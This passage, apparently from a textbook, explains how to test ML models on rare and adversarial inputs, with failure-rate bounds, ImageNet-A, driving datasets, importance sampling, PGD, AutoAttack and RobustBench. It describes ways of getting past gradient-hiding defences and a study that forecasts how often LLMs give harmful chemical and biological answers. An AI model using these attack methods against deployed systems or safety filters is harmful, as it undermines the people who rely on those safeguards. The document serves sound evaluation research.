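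A model with a perfect test score may still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 for 10,000 trials. A single failure raises this limit to about 4.7/n.

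American drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). An automated car would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often. Road deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles, so the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show the same for deaths. A change to the car may mean starting the count again (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*).

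### Keeping the images that fool a model

One way to find difficult cases is to run a model on a large pool of images and keep the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the test set ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs of unusual members of known classes, such as a swimming alligator.

The researchers first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out pairs that are easy to confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then downloaded photographs with user-supplied labels from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Two versions of the network ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers dropped a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, and finally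 picked clear images of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and selecting by hand left 80.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of the usual ImageNet images in these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, which has a quite different design, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90%. These networks date from 2021 or earlier.

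Networks that were not used for filtering also score low, which shows that the images are difficult for many models, but comparisons between models are less reliable. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 2,000 images in a pool of 10,000, with 1,000 errors in common. If the tester keeps only the images that fooled A, then A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the pool. Filtering with B would reverse the result. A model that resembles the filtering model shares more of its errors, so it tends to score lower than an equally good model of another design. This could explain part of DeiT-base's lead over the ResNets.

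The filter also concentrates labelling errors. If 1% of the dragonfly photographs showed some other insect, about 814 would be mislabelled. A good classifier would classify nearly all of them as something other than dragonflies, so they would pass the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs that remain. Checking labels by hand is therefore much more important here than in a random sample.

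### Images of no known class

An outlier may also belong to none of the classes a model was trained on, and the model should then reject it. Whether a model should label or reject an unusual input depends on the task. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen, which an object classifier should label as a phone but a defect detector should flag as abnormal.

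Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images, from a larger collection called ImageNet-22K. They removed ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the collection, then kept images that ResNet-50 still confidently assigned to one of those classes. A picture of a Tyrannosaurus is one example, because ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus.

Testers mix these images with ordinary ones from 200 ImageNet classes and rank them all by the model's confidence, lowest first. A good model puts the unknown objects at the top. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible rejection thresholds. Precision is the share of rejected images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the model rejects. A random ranking scores about 16.7%, because one image in six is unknown. ResNet-50 scored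 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%.

Precision, the share of rejections that are correct, depends on how common unknown images are. For example, a model might reject 60% of unknown images and mistakenly reject 5% of known ones. If one image in six is unknown, 71% of its rejections are correct. If only one in 1,000 is unknown, as might be the case in use, about 1.2% of its rejections are correct. The two rejection rates would stay the same at either frequency as long as the images themselves were similar.

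A rejection score also doesn't measure whether the model labels the accepted images correctly, so Spratling notes that a model could score highly while giving random labels to everything it accepts. He also objects to choosing a separate threshold for each set of unknown images, because a deployed system has to apply the same rule to every input. A threshold strict enough to reject the Tyrannosaurus may also reject blurred pictures of a triceratops, and testers will notice this only if they score both with the same threshold.

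### Searching driving records

Companies that test automated cars have recorded millions of miles, nearly all of them uneventful. For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched such records for what they call corner cases. These are objects that block the car's path, or are about to, and are either from an uncommon class, such as dogs, or unusual members of a common one.

CODA's largest source was ONCE, a collection of about a million scenes from Chinese cities. A program grouped the points measured by the car's laser scanner into separate objects. It then removed background such as buildings and vegetation, and every object that an existing detector recognized as common. This eliminated nearly 90% of the scenes. People checked the rest and kept 1,057, or about 0.1% of the collection. With hand-picked scenes from two other datasets, CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects.

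The main score is average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter rules for how closely its box must fit the object. The best detector scored 12.8% on CODA and 40.4% on data similar to its training data. Li and colleagues did not use precision because CODA labels only the corner cases, so correct detections of ordinary cars would count as false alarms. But recall alone favours detectors that draw many boxes. Of two detectors trained on the same data, RetinaNet drew 86 boxes per image and scored 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and scored 8.3%. When each was limited to ten boxes per image, RetinaNet scored 5.4% and Cascade R-CNN scored 5.5%.

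As with ImageNet-A, the filter seems to have made the set harder. The detector that scored 12.8% on all of CODA scored 10.2% on the scenes from ONCE. Those were the only scenes for which the researchers removed objects that another detector recognized. CODA's three parts also come from different countries, which may explain some of the difference.

Li and colleagues take the 0.1% as evidence that corner cases are rare. That figure is probably an underestimate, because their program misses many corner cases. In 309 scenes where people had identified the corner cases without the program's help, it found only 40% of the medium-sized objects and 64% of the large ones, even under a loose matching rule.

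The robotaxi company Waymo released a larger set for testing models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but that many 20-second segments add up to about 22 hours.) The segments fall into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cyclists, and debris or animals on the road. Waymo found the segments by combining fixed rules, such as "another vehicle cuts aggressively into the lane", with searches by a multimodal language model.

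In a case study, this procedure selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or about 0.1%. People then discarded 70% of the selected material as too ordinary, which left about 0.03%. This figure is useful for weighting, but it combines all categories and leaves out whatever the search missed. A tester could estimate the missed share by checking a random sample of the rejected miles. If 10,000 such miles contained no rare events, the missed share could still be as high as 0.03% by the 3/n rule, so the true frequency could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.06%.

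Waymo's set also includes 2,037 segments for training. *HERMES* (2026), which presents a driving system for rare situations, adds its own labels to the training and validation segments. A high test score shows that a model trained on such segments can handle rare scenes, but not necessarily kinds of scene it wasn't trained on.

### Labelled groups and the worst of them

If test examples have labels for subgroups, such as skin type, weather or region, testers can calculate accuracy for each subgroup. The lowest result is the worst-group accuracy, the main score for the satellite images in WILDS. At the screening clinic, the classifier that always answers "benign" has high clean accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% when the groups are the two diagnoses.

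*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary test scores discourage developers from looking for failures on rare cases. A score that counts every example equally depends mostly on common cases, and a system with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%. Testers can also group examples by context. A missed stop sign is more dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing, so a test of sign detection could record whether pedestrians are present.

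Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably requires enough examples in every group. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 examples of each. By chance, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 81.5% on average. The model will appear to have a weak group although it has none, and the lowest score tends to fall further as more small groups are added. A tester can check whether the weakness is real by testing the model on new examples from the lowest-scoring group.

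The measure also covers only the groups that someone thought to label. If the clinic records skin type but not tattoos, the average for each skin type hides any failure on tattooed skin.

### Restoring the real frequencies

Once testers know each group's share of real use, they can combine the results. If group k has share wₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

overall accuracy = Σₖ wₖaₖ.

The table shows an example with three groups. The last two columns give each group's contribution in percentage points.

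| Group | Share of real use | Accuracy | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 98% | 93.10 | 1.90 |
| Unusual | 4.9% | 80% | 3.92 | 0.98 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | | 97.06 | 2.94 |

The weighted accuracy is 97.1%. A test set with equal numbers from each group would give an unweighted accuracy of 72.7%, which is far too low as an estimate of performance in use.

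With 1,000 examples per group, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the rare group and 0.8 for the weighted total. A random sample of 3,000 would estimate the total to within 0.6 points but would contain only about three rare cases. Oversampling the rare group and weighting the results therefore gives a usable measurement of the rare cases, with slightly less precision on the total.

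The weighted total still barely reflects accuracy on the rare group. If the model's accuracy on rare cases rose from 40% to 100%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. Testers therefore need to report the accuracy of each group as well as the total.

### Importance sampling

The same idea works without separate groups if the tester knows how likely each case is. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The real failure rate is

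Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [ P(x)/q(x) ] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the test cases, with each failure weighted by P(x)/q(x). This method, called importance sampling, lets testers make dangerous cases common in the test set and still get the correct failure rate on average, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a real failure can occur.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 10% of those and in no others. The real crash rate is then 1 in 100,000 encounters. If the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the encounters, 5% of tests end in a crash. To recover the real rate, the tester weights each crash by the real frequency of hard braking divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Multiplying 5% by 0.0002 gives 1 in 100,000. To estimate this rate to within 30% with 90% confidence,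 the tester would need about 3 million natural encounters but only about 570 altered ones.

Real traffic is much harder to handle because many vehicles act at every moment. If a tester changed the behaviour of all of them, the weight of a test would be the product of hundreds of ratios and would vary enormously from one test to the next. In a 2021 study, Feng and colleagues avoided this by changing the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. Otherwise, the vehicles in their simulated motorway traffic behaved with the frequencies recorded from drivers in Michigan.

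To choose this vehicle, a program calculated the criticality of each manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make. Criticality is the natural probability of the manoeuvre multiplied by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. A tested car's software is usually secret, so the program used standard models of driver behaviour instead. It then selected the vehicle with the highest total criticality and drew that vehicle's manoeuvre from the natural frequencies with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to criticality. Because q(x) is then at least ε · P(x), no single choice can have a weight above 1/ε. With ε = 0.5 the limit is 2, which protects the estimate if the driver model is wrong about a manoeuvre. For one of the tested cars, the program altered only about 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

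Each test covered 400 metres, and the researchers counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Study and tested system | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, car based on standard driver models | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| 2021, car trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |
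| 2023, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |

The second car crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types agreed with those in natural traffic, but only to within the 30% margin, so a bias of 10% could have gone unnoticed.

In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when the other vehicles should make dangerous manoeuvres. Ordinary training failed because almost everything in traffic is irrelevant to crashes, so they removed the uncritical moments (99.3% of all time steps in one experiment) from the training data. In the altered traffic, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100, because the crashes had unequal weights. An estimate that depends mainly on a few heavily weighted crashes is less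 precise than one from the same number of equally weighted crashes. Reaching the 30% margin therefore took about 290 crashes in the altered traffic, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

A test can produce more crashes and still give a wrong estimate of how often they happen naturally. In one variant, the network learned from traffic that it was making more and more dangerous. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the weighted estimate of the natural crash rate was too low.

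The method is unbiased only for the simulated natural traffic. The 2021 data came from motorway driving on dry roads in daylight, and the simulation completed every lane change within one second. A danger that never occurs in the simulation, such as a loose tyre in the road, has a P(x) of zero there, so weighting cannot include it in the estimate.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

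A company may test a language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the smaller test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. The researchers therefore measure each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

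Even if p, the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, is small, a harmful answer becomes likely over enough queries. If p is 0.0001 for each of 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63%. Some queries are much more dangerous than others, so the main task is to predict the largest p in a much larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The theory of extreme values suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Let ψ(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Then

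ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring −ln p to 3.89, which is a p of about 2%. The company should therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

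For one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful text, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings.

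The 3/n rule provides much less information from the same sample. If 900 queries produce no harmful answer, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate, which allows up to 300 harmful answers to 90,000 queries. The forecast uses the probabilities behind the answers, but it assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. If a rare type of query is absent from the 900 and works differently, the ten highest scores will not reflect its effect.

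Both methods assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their experiments involved at most a thousandfold increase in queries, so forecasts for billions of queries are still untested. Testers can use an optimized attack to search for harmful queries instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance, but the attack may find queries so unusual that no user would ever send them.

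### When shares or costs are unknown

Often nobody knows how common each kind of case will be. If the rare group in the three-group example made up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, and the common group shrank to match, overall accuracy would fall only from 97.1% to 96.5%, but there would be ten times as many rare failures. A tester who is unsure of the shares can calculate overall accuracy for each plausible mixture. The worst group's accuracy, 40% in this example, is a very cautious lower bound on overall accuracy for any mixture, provided that accuracy within each group stays the same.

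Some errors also do more harm than others. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare a self-driving car that misclassifies a can on the street with one that misclassifies a pedestrian. If each rare failure in the example does 100 times as much harm as any other error, the rare group accounts for 2% of the errors but 68% of the total harm.

Some tests include such judgements in the score. For Waymo's set, people rated three possible paths in each scene, starting from 10 points. They took off two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency. An unsafe path can therefore lose only two points, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress, although raters could take off more when faults occurred together. A model gets the rating of the path that its plan matches most favourably, reduced if the match is not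 close enough. Its score for a scene never falls below 4, even if it turns right where all three rated paths turn left.

Among the systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, the best averaged 7.99. They consider 6 the minimum score for a safe and feasible path. An average of 8 could mean that every plan was good, or that two-thirds scored 10 and one-third scored 4. A buyer concerned about safety would want to know the share of scenes that scored below 6 as well as the average.

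Choosing between two models may not require exact figures for how frequent each kind of case is or how harmful its errors are. Suppose a second model is 97.5% accurate on common cases, 80% on unusual ones and 90% on rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 96.6%, slightly below the first model's 97.1%. Per 100 inputs, it makes 0.475 more errors on common cases and 0.05 fewer on rare ones, so it is the better choice if an error on a rare case is more than 9.5 times as harmful as one on a common case. If rare cases were ten times rarer, the threshold would be about 95 times. Only the product of frequency and relative harm matters, and a hospital that can estimate neither exactly may still be sure that the product is large enough to favor the second model.

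## How can a test include inputs chosen to make the model fail?

For each model, a tester can run a program that searches for a small change to a test image that makes that model err. A weak search can miss such changes and make the model look more robust than it is. The tester also has to check that the altered image still shows what its label says.

### Why a fixed file is a weak test

Adversarial examples made against one model may not fool another, so producing them once and giving every developer the same file, as with ImageNet-C, would be simpler but less reliable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. The search for adversarial examples could change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

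| Images | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| From a search against a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| From a search against a second copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| From a search against the network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| From a search against the network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A file made with the ordinary copy would have suggested that the network was almost immune to attack.

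A fixed file of test inputs can also rank models wrongly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found in *RobustBench* that adversarial examples made against robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones. An undefended network could therefore score well on a file of such examples even if an attack aimed directly at it succeeded on every image. ImageNet-A has a similar bias because its images were filtered with two ResNet-50 networks. Developers can also train on a file once it is public.

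### Projected gradient descent

The standard method of searching for inputs that make the model fail is projected gradient descent (PGD). The tester first limits how much each colour value can change, for example to 8/255 when values run from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest allowed change then has a Euclidean length of 1.74, reached when every value changes by the full 8/255.

1. Change each colour value by a random amount within the limit.
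2. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that has passed the limit to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and count the search as successful if the model's answer becomes wrong.

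In symbols, with step size α, correct label y and projection Π, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Suppose a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and may change by at most 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 103, and the step size is 2. If raising the value keeps increasing the loss, the value moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

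Repeating the calculation matters because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against an attack that took one large step, ten points higher than against one that took 20 small steps. Restarting the search from other random points also helps find failures. On MNIST, their network was 93.2% accurate against one search of 40 steps per image, but 89.3% accurate against 20 searches of 100 steps each. Accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the tester also reports how thorough the search was.

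For several images, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points. The searches found many different altered images, but their losses were very similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from networks whose gradients help guide the search, and other developers soon proposed defences without such gradients.

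### Defences that hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the network classifies the image. Raising a value from 100 to 101 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the attacker may still raise the value to 108, which the defence rounds to 110. The network then receives a larger change than the limit allows, and the defence has fixed none of the network's errors.

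Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways defences hide gradients and how an attacker can get around each one. Some defences use rounding or similar operations, which make the gradient zero or wrong. The attacker can run the defence as usual but leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient, which works because the rounded image closely resembles the original. Other defences alter the input or the network at random, so the gradient changes each time it is calculated. The attacker averages it over many random draws. A third group processes the image in a long loop, which makes gradients extremely small or large. The attacker describes the image with other variables, chosen so that the search can bypass the loop.

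Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, within the limits set by each defence's developers. Seven of the nine hid gradients. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not hide gradients, and its accuracy stayed at 47%.

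They also list signs that a search is failing for the wrong reason:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack that makes no use of the gradient does better than one that follows it;
- the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change;
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed;
- a larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

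The fourth sign, for example, shows that errors exist within the limit and that the gradient search failed to reach them. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated a defence without these signs as proven. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs are not a conclusive test.

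### AutoAttack

A developer who tests their own defence has to choose the attack's step size, loss and number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices with AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks with the same settings for every model. It counts an image as an error if any of the attacks succeeds.

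- A version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and then continues from the best point so far.
- A second version uses a different loss and tries to turn the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the largest loss within the limit.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's output scores, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

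The second loss deals with a way of hiding gradients that developers may not even notice. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, all the model's answers stay the same, but the probability of the best wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes zero with it. For a correctly classified image with scores z₁ > z₂ > z₃, Croce and Hein's loss is

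−(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃).

This is −0.5 both for the scores 5, 3 and 1 and for 500, 300 and 100, so rescaling has no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. One network uses adversarial training, one uses a method called neural level sets, and one uses k-winners-take-all, which passes on only the strongest signals in each layer.

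| | Adversarial training | Neural level sets | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.1% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Developers' figure under attack | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| PGD with the new loss | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |

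On the network trained with adversarial training, the three attacks that use gradients give nearly the same result. On each of the other two networks, at least one attack fails almost completely, and a tester who ran only that attack would have thought the network nearly immune. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every error.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

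Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack as the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The main list limits the change to each colour value to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. These rules exclude models that AutoAttack cannot measure reliably, including some that may be robust. For example, a classifier that uses randomized smoothing is not eligible because it takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the image. Developers must also publish a description of their method and share the trained network.

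The leaderboard lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The last figure is needed because developers may design defences that happen to withstand AutoAttack but not other attacks. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable. This happened with a k-winners-take-all network. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

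In April 2026, a network from 2024 still led the CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench, with an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' method scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% scored 0.0%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the leading network, came second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack that replaced the added operation when calculating gradients reduced this to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone also tested it on examples made against the network it was based on. Examples transferred from another network are usually weaker than those found by searching against the target directly, so their success suggests that the direct search had been working badly.

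### A failed search is not a proof

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Accuracy under the attacks tried is therefore an upper bound on adversarial robustness. A lower bound requires a verification program, which tries to prove for each image that no change within the permitted range can alter the model's answer. Images for which it finds no proof remain undecided.

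Some networks have both a proven accuracy and a measured accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein report an MNIST network with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Its true robustness on the 10,000 test images lies between these values, so only 64 images are undecided. On CIFAR-10, a small network on the leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, but its accuracy on unmodified images is only 44.73%. The leading network classifies more than twice as many images correctly under attack, but the leaderboard lists no proof for it, and a stronger attack might lower its score.

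Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on robustness, because proofs often greatly underestimate the robustness of networks not trained with verification in mind. Someone who needs a guarantee for a particular image would still want a proof. Both kinds of figure apply only to the chosen limit on changes to the input, so a clinic could not use either to learn what happens when a photograph is rotated.

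### Does the altered image still match its label?

As with noise, the limit must be small enough that the correct answer stays the same. If it exceeds half the brightness scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier could then be more than 10% accurate on ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues use this to criticize a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. The one-step attack in that paper must have been too weak.

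At 8/255 the problem is harder to see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, came across it when they asked why nobody had got close to 100%. They first tested whether developers had used too little computation. After training networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, they fitted the formula

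loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other quantities are estimates. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

The formula was useful for networks of ordinary size. It indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, compared with 70.69% for the older one. But the formula also predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors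 of the time. The best network took more than 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion and could be well off.

They then looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. An image of a horse, for instance, might have been altered to look like another animal. The rest of the invalid images showed nothing recognizable.

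If people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the level that the formula predicts, but the evidence is limited because the sample was only three people from one team and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 images. The comparison with the network also favours the people, because the images were altered to fool the network, not them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human figures do not show how people would do if an attack were aimed at them.

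Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction would not apply directly to other networks, because attacking another network produces different altered images, which people would also have to check. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that can produce only valid images. Until such attacks exist, a tester has to choose between a smaller limit, which misses some real errors, and regular human checks.

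### Adversarial tests for text

Validity is an even greater problem in text because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an attack replaces "good" with "decent" in a film review, the review is still positive, but replacing it with "passable" may make it neutral. A program that picks substitutes by similarity often makes such mistakes.

*Adversarial GLUE*, or AdvGLUE (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), combined automatic attacks with human checks. It applied 14 attack methods, including typing errors, synonyms and distracting additions, to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. These tasks include judging whether a review is positive and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. People then labelled the altered texts, and the researchers removed the automatically generated examples that had changed the meaning or misled people as well, which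 were about 90% of the total. Without this step, most of the mistakes counted against models would have been due to wrong labels.

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020), people wrote the difficult items. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A writer received a passage and one of the three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was correct but the model would choose another. When the model chose wrongly, other people checked that the writer's answer was right. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new items, and writers tried to fool that one, for three rounds in all. Human writers can exploit weaknesses that no word-swapping program would find, such as poor arithmetic with dates, but they work slowly and tend to reuse tricks that have worked.

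Both projects produced a fixed set of inputs, so they share the disadvantage described at the start of this section. A later model may do well on these inputs because it lacks the weaknesses of the models that the attackers and writers faced, but it may have other weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

### Are small pixel changes a realistic threat?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most work on defences studied an abstract game unrelated to any specific security problem. Attackers seldom have a reason to keep their changes invisible. Nick Frosst of Google Brain has pointed out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down. Researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a visible strip of black tape on a speed limit sign to make a car's camera system misread it. The tape changed pixel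 values by more than a limit of 8/255 would allow.

An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it. The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about one in 16 ordinary test images, so the attacker could try different images until the network gets one wrong.

Those who defend the small limit value it mainly as a way to find weaknesses that averages hide. The ordinary network on RobustBench gets nearly 95% of clean images right, but an almost invisible change can make it fail on all of them. The search can also uncover differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that many robust networks lost far more accuracy on deer than their results on clean images would suggest. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on the leaderboard does not guarantee safety in use.

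Some uses don't require a search for worst-case inputs. At a clinic where staff take the photographs and nobody gains from a wrong diagnosis, the average error under realistic blur and lighting matters more. A noise test would also reveal part of the weakness that such a search finds, since the error rate in noise roughly predicts the size of the smallest change that causes an error. People do try to evade a filter for banned images, but they can crop, recolour or redraw a picture as long as it stays recognizable. The filter's developers would learn more from a search over those changes than from one that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

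## Does a model that withstands noise also withstand changes found in the world?

Sometimes it does. Training on noise and other artificial damage tends to help with real changes that affect images in a similar way, such as blur. It helps little with changes in what the images show, such as shops that look different in another country. Testers can also use a model's responses to artificial damage to find images it is likely to fail on in real conditions, but that is a different task from predicting which of two models is more robust.

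### A comparison of 204 models

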